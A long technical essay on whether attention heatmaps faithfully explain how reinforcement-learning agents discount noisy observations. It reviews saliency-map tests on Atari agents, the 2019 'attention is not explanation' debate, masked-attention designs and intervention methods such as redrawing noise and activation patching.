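An object added to the ring has a sixth of the effect on the agent trained with noise that it has on the other agent, which is the reduction an ideal observer would show. The heatmaps don't show this difference, since they give the ring the same total weight for both agents. The network must be discounting the ring somewhere other than in its total weight. The 36 changes under redrawing don't contradict this. If 30 of them came when no object appeared in the two inner rings, the agent was using the outermost ring only when it had no better information.

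Suppose the noisy agent normally collects 180 objects, but 172 when its ring is redrawn from other moments. Then $\Delta r$ is −0.04, so the agent still gets some use from the ring. If it had still collected 180 and redrawing had never changed an action, the agent would be ignoring a ring that could still help it. These counts would describe only one pair of networks, so a claim about training with noise in general would need several pairs.

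### A pasted fish and deleted weights

Mott and colleagues used two of the cruder tests on their Atari agents. In one, an insertion, they pasted a fish into Seaquest to show that what the agent attends to directly influences its actions and doesn't merely accompany them. The agent attacked the fish, which is good evidence that a newly bright region can drive an action. But this is a single demonstration, with no count of how often it worked, and it doesn't test the dark regions.

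Deleting weights does test them. When Mott and colleagues removed the weights below a tenth of the largest in each map, they saw no loss of performance. They ran each of the four games 15 times with this cut-off and 15 times without it:

| Game | Score with low weights deleted, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

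None of the four figures is far from 100% given its uncertainty, so there is no clear loss. But two of them are more than a tenth below 100%, and on Breakout a true loss of about a third would be within twice the uncertainty. The test shows that the agents didn't depend heavily on the faint regions, but it is too imprecise to rule out that they used them.

The same cut-off would remove a good deal from the graded-noise heatmap. Its inner cells average 0.066, so the cut-off is at least 0.0066, while the outermost cells average 0.006. Most of the outermost ring would go, and with it up to 14% of the total weight. (Mott and colleagues apply the cut-off to each head separately, so the exact cells would differ.)

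The blurring test also linked individual heads to outputs by measuring how much blurring each spot changed the agent's policy and its estimate of future reward. In Ms. Pacman, the spots that most affected the policy lay around the player and matched the bright region of one head. The spots that most affected the reward estimate matched the bright region of another head, which covered possible paths further ahead and had little to do with the next move.

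### How often the explanations held up

Most claims about agents' attention were never tested this way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used a saliency map as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the nine claims based on attention maps came with a test. Several of those nine were by Mott and colleagues, about agents that scan the path ahead or watch a fixed spot, and the fish experiment doesn't test those claims.

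In one of the three tests, inserting an object had the opposite result to inserting the fish. Researchers suspected that an agent playing Ms. Pacman had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet next to one of them. The agent left the pellet and carried on as in training.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations themselves, using ToyBox, a set of Atari-like games whose state a researcher can edit. Their agents had no attention layer. The researchers made the maps by computing gradients, blurring parts of the image and covering objects.

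In Breakout, the map highlights the tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation was that agents aim for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. It faded when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it, so the highlight had depended at least partly on where the tunnel was.

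The second case concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as much as the player. The explanation being tested was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, so the score did influence its behaviour, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight was at most 0.29 for any of the three kinds of map, so a researcher who had only the maps couldn't have told a harmful change from a milder one.

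The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. In 1,000 frames of normal play, distance and highlighting were weakly correlated for two of the five enemies, at about −0.3. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, so the weak link was a coincidence of how that episode went.

None of the three explanations fully held up, and Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Their results don't show how often maps fail in general, because they chose behaviours that were unusual, interesting or popular, and trained all their agents with the same algorithm. The Breakout and enemy tests also checked whether the highlight followed the change, not whether the agent's actions did, so an agent could aim for tunnels without the map showing it.

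Researchers have continued to explain agents with attention. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 15 works that do so.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the best recent case of a map agreeing with an intervention, Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, with $\Delta r$ approaching −1, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, and no agent played worse.

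The control makes this convincing because it shows that not every change of colour hurt performance. But the test doesn't give a rule for converting relevance into influence. Recolouring bricks with 20% of the relevance made no measurable difference, though that share is larger than the 14% of attention weight on the outermost ring under graded noise. The bricks' new colour was also unfamiliar, so the test may measure how the agents cope with novelty more than what they normally use the bricks for.

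Editing the game's memory, so that the game itself renders the changed frame, avoids some of this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach with HackAtari, a library of more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Most variations make a game simpler, so a person should do at least as well as before. An agent that does worse on a simpler version has probably learned a shortcut.

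Other recent work makes the change inside the network, by activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot policies, writes the effect of copying the vector at layer $\ell$ from a clean run into a run on a corrupted input as

$$AcP(\ell)=M\bigl(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\bigr)-M\bigl(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr)$$

where $M$ is any number computed from the output, such as the gap between two Q-values. Each vector needs its own run of the network, which is expensive in a large model but trivial in one as small as DA3-X. There it could also separate two explanations that the heatmap can't. The researcher would take a view with a false object and a view without it, and copy over first only the attention weights and then only the value vectors. If copying the weights accounts for most of the effect, the object acts by drawing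 attention. If copying the values does, it acts through its content.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the method. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses 100 pairs of boards to study language models that learned a board game by reinforcement learning. The boards in each pair differ only in the position of one opposing piece, but each has a different single best move, so an agent must respond to that difference to play both correctly. Pairs of grid-world views that differ in one object and have different best actions would be just as useful, because if the agent failed to respond, it couldn't be because the object was irrelevant. The paper also found that information about whose turn it was stayed readable inside the network, although the direction that encoded it in the middle layers did not by itself drive the move.

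*STAGE* (2026) reports something similar for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In 100 examples, the researchers copied internal states from a run with a different target into the original run. Only 37% of the actions moved towards the action for the new target. On average, the patched actions were slightly further from that action than the unpatched ones (1.344 against 1.290). The researchers call this a preliminary check of a single layer. Still, information about the target was readable in that layer and had little of the expected effect. This is a version of the bottom left result in the four-outcome table.

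### Agents that act only on what they select

Some designs try to make these tests unnecessary by discarding whatever the agent doesn't attend to. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, divide a game image into 529 overlapping patches. Each patch's attention weights divide one vote among all the patches, and the agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes. A small recurrent network then chooses the action using only the positions of those ten patches, not their contents. Gradients can't pass through this hard selection, so the researchers trained the agent with an evolutionary method, which keeps the best of many random variations.

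All 529 patches help determine which ones are selected. A change in a dark, unselected patch can therefore affect the action, but only by altering which other patches are selected.

The researchers trained the agent on a driving game and then changed the scenery without retraining. The table compares its average scores over 100 episodes with those of two agents that have no such selection:

| Agent | Original | New colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
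|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

One would expect this if the agent ignored the scenery. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based agents. When they added a false lane next to the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with videos, the agent attended to a cat instead of the road.

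With random noise in the background, the agent trained on grass failed completely, scoring −58. An agent trained from scratch with the noise learned to drive, but not well, and scored 577. All the patches it selected lay on the noise rather than the road. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that it located the lane from the number of selected patches to the left and right. It scored 660 with 20 patches instead of ten, and 452 with five, which fits a strategy of counting patches.

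The road determined this agent's actions because it was the one place without noise, although a heatmap would seem to show the agent attending to the noise and missing the road. Redrawing the noise would probably change which patches were selected but leave the number on each side about the same, so the action would rarely change. Moving the road, which is dark on the map, would change the action immediately.

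*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) uses a softer design. Each input goes to its own copy of the same small network, and attention combines the results regardless of their order. The agent therefore has to recognise an input by how it behaves over time, whereas DA3-X can recognise a noisy cell by its place. When swinging up and balancing a pole, an agent trained with five inputs scored 472 on average. It scored 461 when five channels of random noise were added at test time. Scores varied enough that a difference of 11 across 1,000 episodes could easily be chance. An ordinary network's score fell from 593 to 137.

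That comparison favors the attention agent. The ordinary network had trained with ten inputs, each of the five readings given twice, so the noise replaced inputs it had learned to use. The noise was also weak, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the attention agent, a channel's contribution is its attention weight times its raw reading, so weak noise contributes little even at a high weight. The design has no hard cut-off, so the agent was not guaranteed to ignore the extra channels. To find out whether its attention weights protected it from the noise, one would have to repeat the test with stronger noise.

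The most recent of these designs cuts individual connections. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, give every attention weight a mask that is either 1 or 0, drawn at random with a probability that the network learns. A masked connection drops out before the softmax, so it affects neither the mixture nor the other weights. To keep most masks closed, training adds the penalty

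$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\alpha-\frac{|A^{\text{out}}|}{\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

where $|A^{\text{out}}|$ is the number of open paths from the inputs to the output through all the layers, $\mu$ is the largest possible number, and $\alpha$ (not an attention weight here) is the target share, usually 0.05. Counting paths through all the layers deals with the problem that made single-layer maps unreliable in deeper networks. A token with no open path can't contribute its content to the output.

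Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten games and tested them on 100 levels that the agents had never seen. They compared ordinary attention, a learned mask over the pixels, and their own method. The table gives the average returns in four of the games:

| Game | Ordinary attention, unseen levels | Pixel mask, unseen levels | Masked attention, unseen levels | Masked attention, training levels |
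|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 | 13.24 |
| Bigfish | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 | 26.51 |
| Heist | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 | 8.36 |
| Maze | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 | 9.77 |

Masked attention did better than ordinary attention on the unseen levels of all ten games, with a very large gain in Dodgeball. Horsch and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of unnecessary information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because masking also raised the return on the Dodgeball training levels from 5.33 to 13.24, so these agents had learned the game better. Even with masking, the return in Maze and Heist was about half as high on unseen levels as on training levels. An agent in a maze has to consider nearly the whole picture, so there is little that masking can remove.

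The pixel mask did worse than no mask in six of the ten games. The network that computes it looks at the entire image, so an unfamiliar level can disrupt the mask. In an unseen Dodgeball level, the agent with this mask still focused on an area around itself, but the other information it used didn't appear meaningful. Each new mask in the first attention layer depends on only two tokens, so an unfamiliar background has less chance to interfere.

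Even so, the mask closes a path only for the current view, because it depends on what the two tokens contain. A false object could open a path that was closed while its cell was empty. The tokens also come from filters that blend neighbouring pixels, so content from a masked spot can still get through in the token next to it. To find out whether such an agent ignored a noisy ring, a researcher would still have to redraw the noise and count the actions that changed.

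## How far a heatmap can count as an explanation

Redrawing the noise in a region shows whether that region affects an agent's actions, but most papers that print an attention map skip this test and treat the map itself as the explanation. NLP researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that is justified. The first papers in the dispute all tested text classifiers, and some of their objections are much weaker for DA3-X because it has only one attention layer and one read-out token.

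### Agreement with gradients

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

Their networks did jobs such as telling good film reviews from bad ones and finding diabetes in hospital discharge notes. Most had a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions before the attention layer, so each word's vector also holds information about the words around it. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

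$$\tau=P(\text{two words in the same order})-P(\text{two words in opposite orders})$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table shows averages for four of the tasks. The context-free encoder processes each word on its own.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, context-free encoder | Leaving words out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
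| Film reviews, negative | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Discharge notes, diabetes | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

A Kendall $\tau$ of 0.07 means that attention and gradients order about 54% of word pairs the same way, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while a $\tau$ of 0.79 means they agree on about 90%. Across all the tasks, $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.50 to 0.79 for the context-free one.

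DA3-X resembles the context-free networks, because each token holds a single cell until the attention layer mixes them. The weak correlations that made Jain and Wallace's paper famous are therefore little evidence about DA3-X. But the strong correlations are less reassuring than they look, because Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient's route through the attention scores. In a context-free network, that leaves a gradient proportional to the word's attention weight times a factor for the word itself, so some agreement is automatic. Leaving words out is a more independent check, and there too the correlation was about 0.375 higher on average with the context-free encoder.

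A later comparison of explanation methods, *Order in the Court* (2021), concluded that agreement between methods shouldn't count as evidence for an explanation unless someone knows the right answer. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) gives an example from networks that plan vehicle routes. Three gradient-based methods had success rates within 0.02 of each other at finding a location whose disturbance would change the network's next decision, yet they disagreed about which kind of input mattered most. If DA3-X's heatmap and a gradient map disagreed about the noisy ring, the disagreement alone wouldn't show which was wrong.

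### Different weights, same prediction

In their other test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's word vectors but replaced its attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the new ones favoured "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Such substitutes were easy to find for most tasks. Discharge notes that indicated diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

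Other attention maps that give the same output must be just as easy to find in a grid world, where most cells are empty. Suppose an object has a value of 1 and an empty cell a value of 0, and a head gives the only object in view a weight of 0.2. The output is 0.2 however the head divides the other 0.8 among the empty cells. One map might give an empty cell at the edge a weight of 0.0005, while another gives the same cell all 0.8.

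But if noise puts a false object in that cell and the weights stay the same, the output rises to 0.2005 with the first map and to 1 with the second. Two maps can therefore give the same output for one view and very different outputs once noise is added. Discounting concerns how the output changes with noise, so the existence of the second map is no evidence that an agent with the first map fails to discount it. It does count against explanations of a single move, such as that the agent went up because it was attending to the empty cell above it.

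In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that an experimenter can't choose attention weights freely, because the network computes them with parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without a network that would produce them, though they acknowledged that these weights might be unlikely under the trained parameters. The objection is especially strong for DA3-X because its heads have fixed scores. A head that gave an empty outermost cell a weight of 0.8 in one scene would favour that cell in nearly every scene.

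Wiegreffe and Pinter then set a fairer challenge. They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions on all texts while attending to different words, by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the two networks' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second difference counts. On film reviews, one copy's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) with a maximum of 0.69. This result is less extreme than Jain and Wallace's substitutes, but it supports their basic point that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its attention map.

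An agent's network can discount a noisy cell by shrinking its value vector instead of its attention weight, so a fairly bright ring of noisy cells in the heatmap doesn't refute discounting. In a one-layer network, a dark ring is safer evidence that the agent discounts those cells.

In a 2019 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained Atari agents with a penalty that grew as the agents' attention spread out. In five of six games, the penalty noticeably sharpened the attention maps without hurting performance. No agent learned the sixth game well, with or without the penalty. The same penalty might darken the outermost ring of a grid-world agent's attention map even if the agent had never seen noise, so agents trained with and without noise need identical training objectives for their maps to be comparable.

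### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the classifier's decision, which is a weaker requirement than explaining how the network uses the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed.

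Researchers tested networks that attended to whole sentences by removing either the sentence with the highest attention weight or another chosen at random. Across four collections of texts, the decision changed only when the top sentence was removed in 8% to 12% of cases, and only when the random one was removed in 1% to 3%. This favours attention as an explanation, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision.

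Researchers removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the network's decision changed, and compared this order with one based on gradients. In ten of the 16 networks whose encoder mixes information across words, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Many decisions did not change until most of the items were gone, so the few words that stood out on a heatmap could not have been the whole reason for those decisions.

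Without such an encoder, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace found with a different test, which makes it fairly convincing that mixing before the attention layer caused much of the trouble. DA3-X does no such mixing. (Multiplying weights by gradients still often beat either alone, so even there the weights left something out.)

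The finding that many small weights can matter together still applies. Under graded noise, the cells of the outermost ring are all dark but together hold 14% of the weight, so their darkness doesn't show that the agent ignores the ring. This objection is weaker for the pure-noise ring, which has hardly any weight in total.

Serrano and Smith started with the brightest items because they wanted the smallest set that supports a decision. To adapt their method to discounting, a researcher would delete the darkest cells first and count how many can be removed before the action changes. As with any deletion of low weights, the result applies only to what the cells displayed at the moments tested.

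### Whether the network needs its attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained classifiers whose attention weights were kept equal. They argued that if these did as well as the originals, the learned weights weren't worth interpreting: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On two collections of news texts, equal weights lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both collections from further study.

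For the remaining four tasks, they took the weights that a trained network had computed for each text and fixed them in a much simpler network that processed each word without its context. If the weights carry information about the words, they should help the simple network too. The table gives the F1 scores, where "Copy" is the network trained to make the same predictions with different attention.

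| Task | Original, learned weights | Original, even weights | Simple network, even weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, copy's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

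The learned weights helped in all four tasks, and the copy's weights were much worse in three of them. This is the best evidence in the dispute that attention weights aren't arbitrary. It doesn't show that the original network relied on the learned weights in the way a heatmap suggests, because a different network was using them.

Both tests would be useful for noisy agents. The scores in *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise* give a rough idea of how the even-weights test might turn out. With the pure-noise ring, DA3-IQN collected 240.2 objects and plain IQN 234.8, each with a spread of about 20, so attention may have contributed nothing in that condition. DA3-DQN, the source of the published heatmaps, had a larger lead over its baseline, so the test would be more worthwhile for that agent.

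The frozen-weights test could also help to distinguish adaptation to noise from a preference for nearby cells. A researcher would train two new, simple networks on noisy views, one with the weights of the noise-trained agent and one with those of a matching agent trained without noise. Both sets of weights favour nearby cells, so if the network with the noise-trained agent's weights performed better, those weights would contain something suited to the noise.

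Attention maps can also change when a model is retrained. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier from eight random starting points. For notes on patients without diabetes, the maps varied a lot between runs, even though no adversary was used to make them differ. How much DA3-DQN's maps vary in this way is unknown, because the 2022 paper printed only single maps.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

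Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what someone wants from one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what drives the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be either without being the other. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a practical criterion for faithfulness is that removing the parts an explanation marks as important should reduce performance in proportion.

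The 2022 heatmaps are very plausible, but almost any heatmap can be given a plausible interpretation. They are bright next to the agent and on objects, and dark where a sensible person wouldn't look. When the weights on the pure-noise ring were near zero, Motokawa and Sugawara concluded that the agent had learned to ignore it. In the heatmap for the noisy edge, the weights away from neighbouring cells and objects ranged from 0.001 to 0.030, slightly higher than without noise. They suggested that the noise had "partially distracted" the agent, but that it still set its weights appropriately. If both lower and higher weights can be taken as signs that the agent copes with noise, no heatmap could have shown that it doesn't.

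A faithful explanation has to predict something that could turn out false. For example, the claim "the agent ignores this ring" predicts that new noise in the ring will almost never change the agent's action, and a researcher can test that in an afternoon.

### Where opinion stands in 2026

*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, described the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output as unlikely to end soon. A year later, Lopardo and colleagues found no conclusive theoretical support for either side. Their theorems support using gradients and perturbations over raw attention weights, but also show why weights and gradients tend to agree in a one-layer network.

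Two results are relevant to agents that receive noisy observations. In a study of how transformers learn topics, a network did nearly as well when its attention was spread evenly, because its other parts compensated. In another study, training on a simple counting task could lead to either of two solutions, one in which the attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and one in which they varied with the tokens' content. Two agents could likewise learn to discount the same ring differently, one by its position and the other by what it displays, and their heatmaps would differ even if they played equally well.

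Researchers still use attention as an explanation, usually with some added check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention offers partial transparency, and supports it with a test that removes the sentences with the highest weights to see how the predictions change. This is a sensible way to check whether high-weight inputs matter, but a claim that an agent discounts noisy observations is about low-weight inputs, which the test doesn't cover.

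The clearest recent result comes from *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026), which studied a fake-voice detector in which six groups of hand-designed sound features attend to 13 layers of a large speech model. Like the 2022 heatmaps, the attention map is an average over four heads. The map was stable when Won resampled the test data, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the resulting maps.

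Won then removed the layers from the attention path one at a time and measured how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention generally did more harm, with a correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28. With only 13 layers, 0.62 is just significant at the usual 5% level and −0.28 can't be distinguished from zero, and both results come from one trained network. Even so, the map was informative about replayed recordings but apparently not about synthetic speech, and this difference couldn't be seen from the map's stability.

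Each of the 2022 heatmaps therefore needs its own redrawing test. Confirming the map for the pure-noise ring, for example, would not confirm the map for graded noise.

Researchers now mostly ask whether a particular attention map passes an intervention test, rather than whether attention in general is an explanation. This approach seems right, and it suits DA3-X quite well. The model's simple structure removes the worst problems that researchers found with attention in text classifiers, and its small size makes the remaining checks easy.

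### Four claims about a noisy ring

"The agent discounts the noise" can mean several things, and people often cite evidence for a modest version to support a much stronger one. The table lists four versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for the pure-noise ring |
|---|---|---|
| The weights on the ring are low | Every head's weights, over many scenes and training runs | Good for one agent in one scene |
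| The action doesn't depend on the ring | New noise in the ring, with a count of changed actions | Indirect, from low weights in a one-layer network |
| It doesn't depend on the ring *because* the ring is noisy | A twin trained with the same window but no noise, and noise that isn't tied to distance | Suggestive, but no twin with a clean 9 × 9 window |
| The agent represents its own uncertainty | An internal signal that follows changes in the noise and alters the action when a researcher changes it | None |

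Motokawa and Sugawara made all four claims. They made the first three in a single sentence, where they reported weights of 0.000, took them to mean that the agent "recognizes that no useful information is located there", and added that it therefore learns to ignore the ring. They made the fourth later, when they wrote that their agents "could use noise to infer the uncertainty of information".

The 2019 dispute was about whether low attention weights show that an agent's action doesn't depend on the ring. In DA3-X that inference is fairly direct if the weights stay near zero whatever the cells hold, though even a small weight could change the choice between nearly tied actions. The same inference would need much more support in a network with several layers.

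The 2019 papers offer little help in explaining what caused the low weights, because they examine whether a classifier used the words it attended to, not why training made it attend to them. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap of one agent would not show whether noise caused its low weights. Testing that requires a second agent, trained the same way but on clean observations.

Claiming that the agent estimates uncertainty goes further still, because an agent whose outermost ring is always noisy can simply learn a low score for that ring without estimating the noise. Training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover the noise level from the network's internal vectors, wouldn't help in this setting. The probe would succeed just by recognising which ring a cell belongs to, so it would succeed even on an agent trained without noise.

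The noise would have to vary between episodes. Suppose the outermost ring of a 7 × 7 window is clean in half of the episodes and has a flip probability of 0.2 in the others, and the agent isn't told which. If 5% of cells hold an object, the ring shows 1.2 objects on average when clean and 5.5 when noisy. An agent that treated the ring as noisy whenever it showed three or more objects would be right about nine times in ten.

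DA3-X's read-out token can collect a rough count of displayed objects, and the layers after the attention layer could in principle rely less on the ring when the count is high. The token's query would stay fixed, so this kind of uncertainty need not appear in the heatmap as a change in how the heads score the ring. To show that the agent represents uncertainty, a researcher would have to find a signal for the noise level with a probe, change that signal while leaving the view alone, and see whether the agent became more or less likely to walk towards an object in the ring. Finding the signal isn't enough, and the Generals.io study that found a head tracking the hidden general was careful about this point.

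### Maps as hypotheses and tests of the trained network

Heatmaps are still useful because they can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test, such as the steady bright cell above one agent and the displayed objects that received no extra weight under graded noise. Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps in the same way. A heatmap also takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the weights.

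The argument that heatmaps take little compute is weaker for small agents than for large ones, though. Redrawing a ring's noise 100 times at each of 400 moments takes 40,000 runs of the network, which is very little compute for a network with one layer and vectors of length 64. Anyone with the compute to train DA3-X for 5,000 episodes has enough to test its map. Motokawa and Sugawara admitted in 2023 that they still had no quantitative evaluation of their explanations.

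The other option is to analyse the trained network directly instead of starting from its attention. *Order in the Court* cites researchers who questioned why the faithfulness of attention matters when other methods measure an input's importance more directly. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) make a similar case for groups of agents in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the common approach of designing agents to be easy to interpret from the start often limits performance and scales badly, and they recommend methods that work on any trained network as it is. These include tracing relevance back to the input, activation patching, probes, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that a person may be able to recognise.

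The position paper reports no experiments and calls its own research directions speculative. But its argument fits the 2022 experiment well, because plain DQN coped with the pure-noise ring almost as well as DA3-DQN, and an attention map can describe only DA3-DQN. Methods such as activation patching work on both agents.

Poupart and colleagues warn that saliency maps and similar tools can create illusions of understanding and that their results often have little predictive power. They add that researchers lack reliable ways to evaluate these tools because nobody knows the true explanation. A simulated grid world reduces this last problem. The experimenter sets the noise, knows which displayed objects are false, and can calculate how much an ideal observer would trust each one, which provides at least a known standard for measuring the agent's behaviour.
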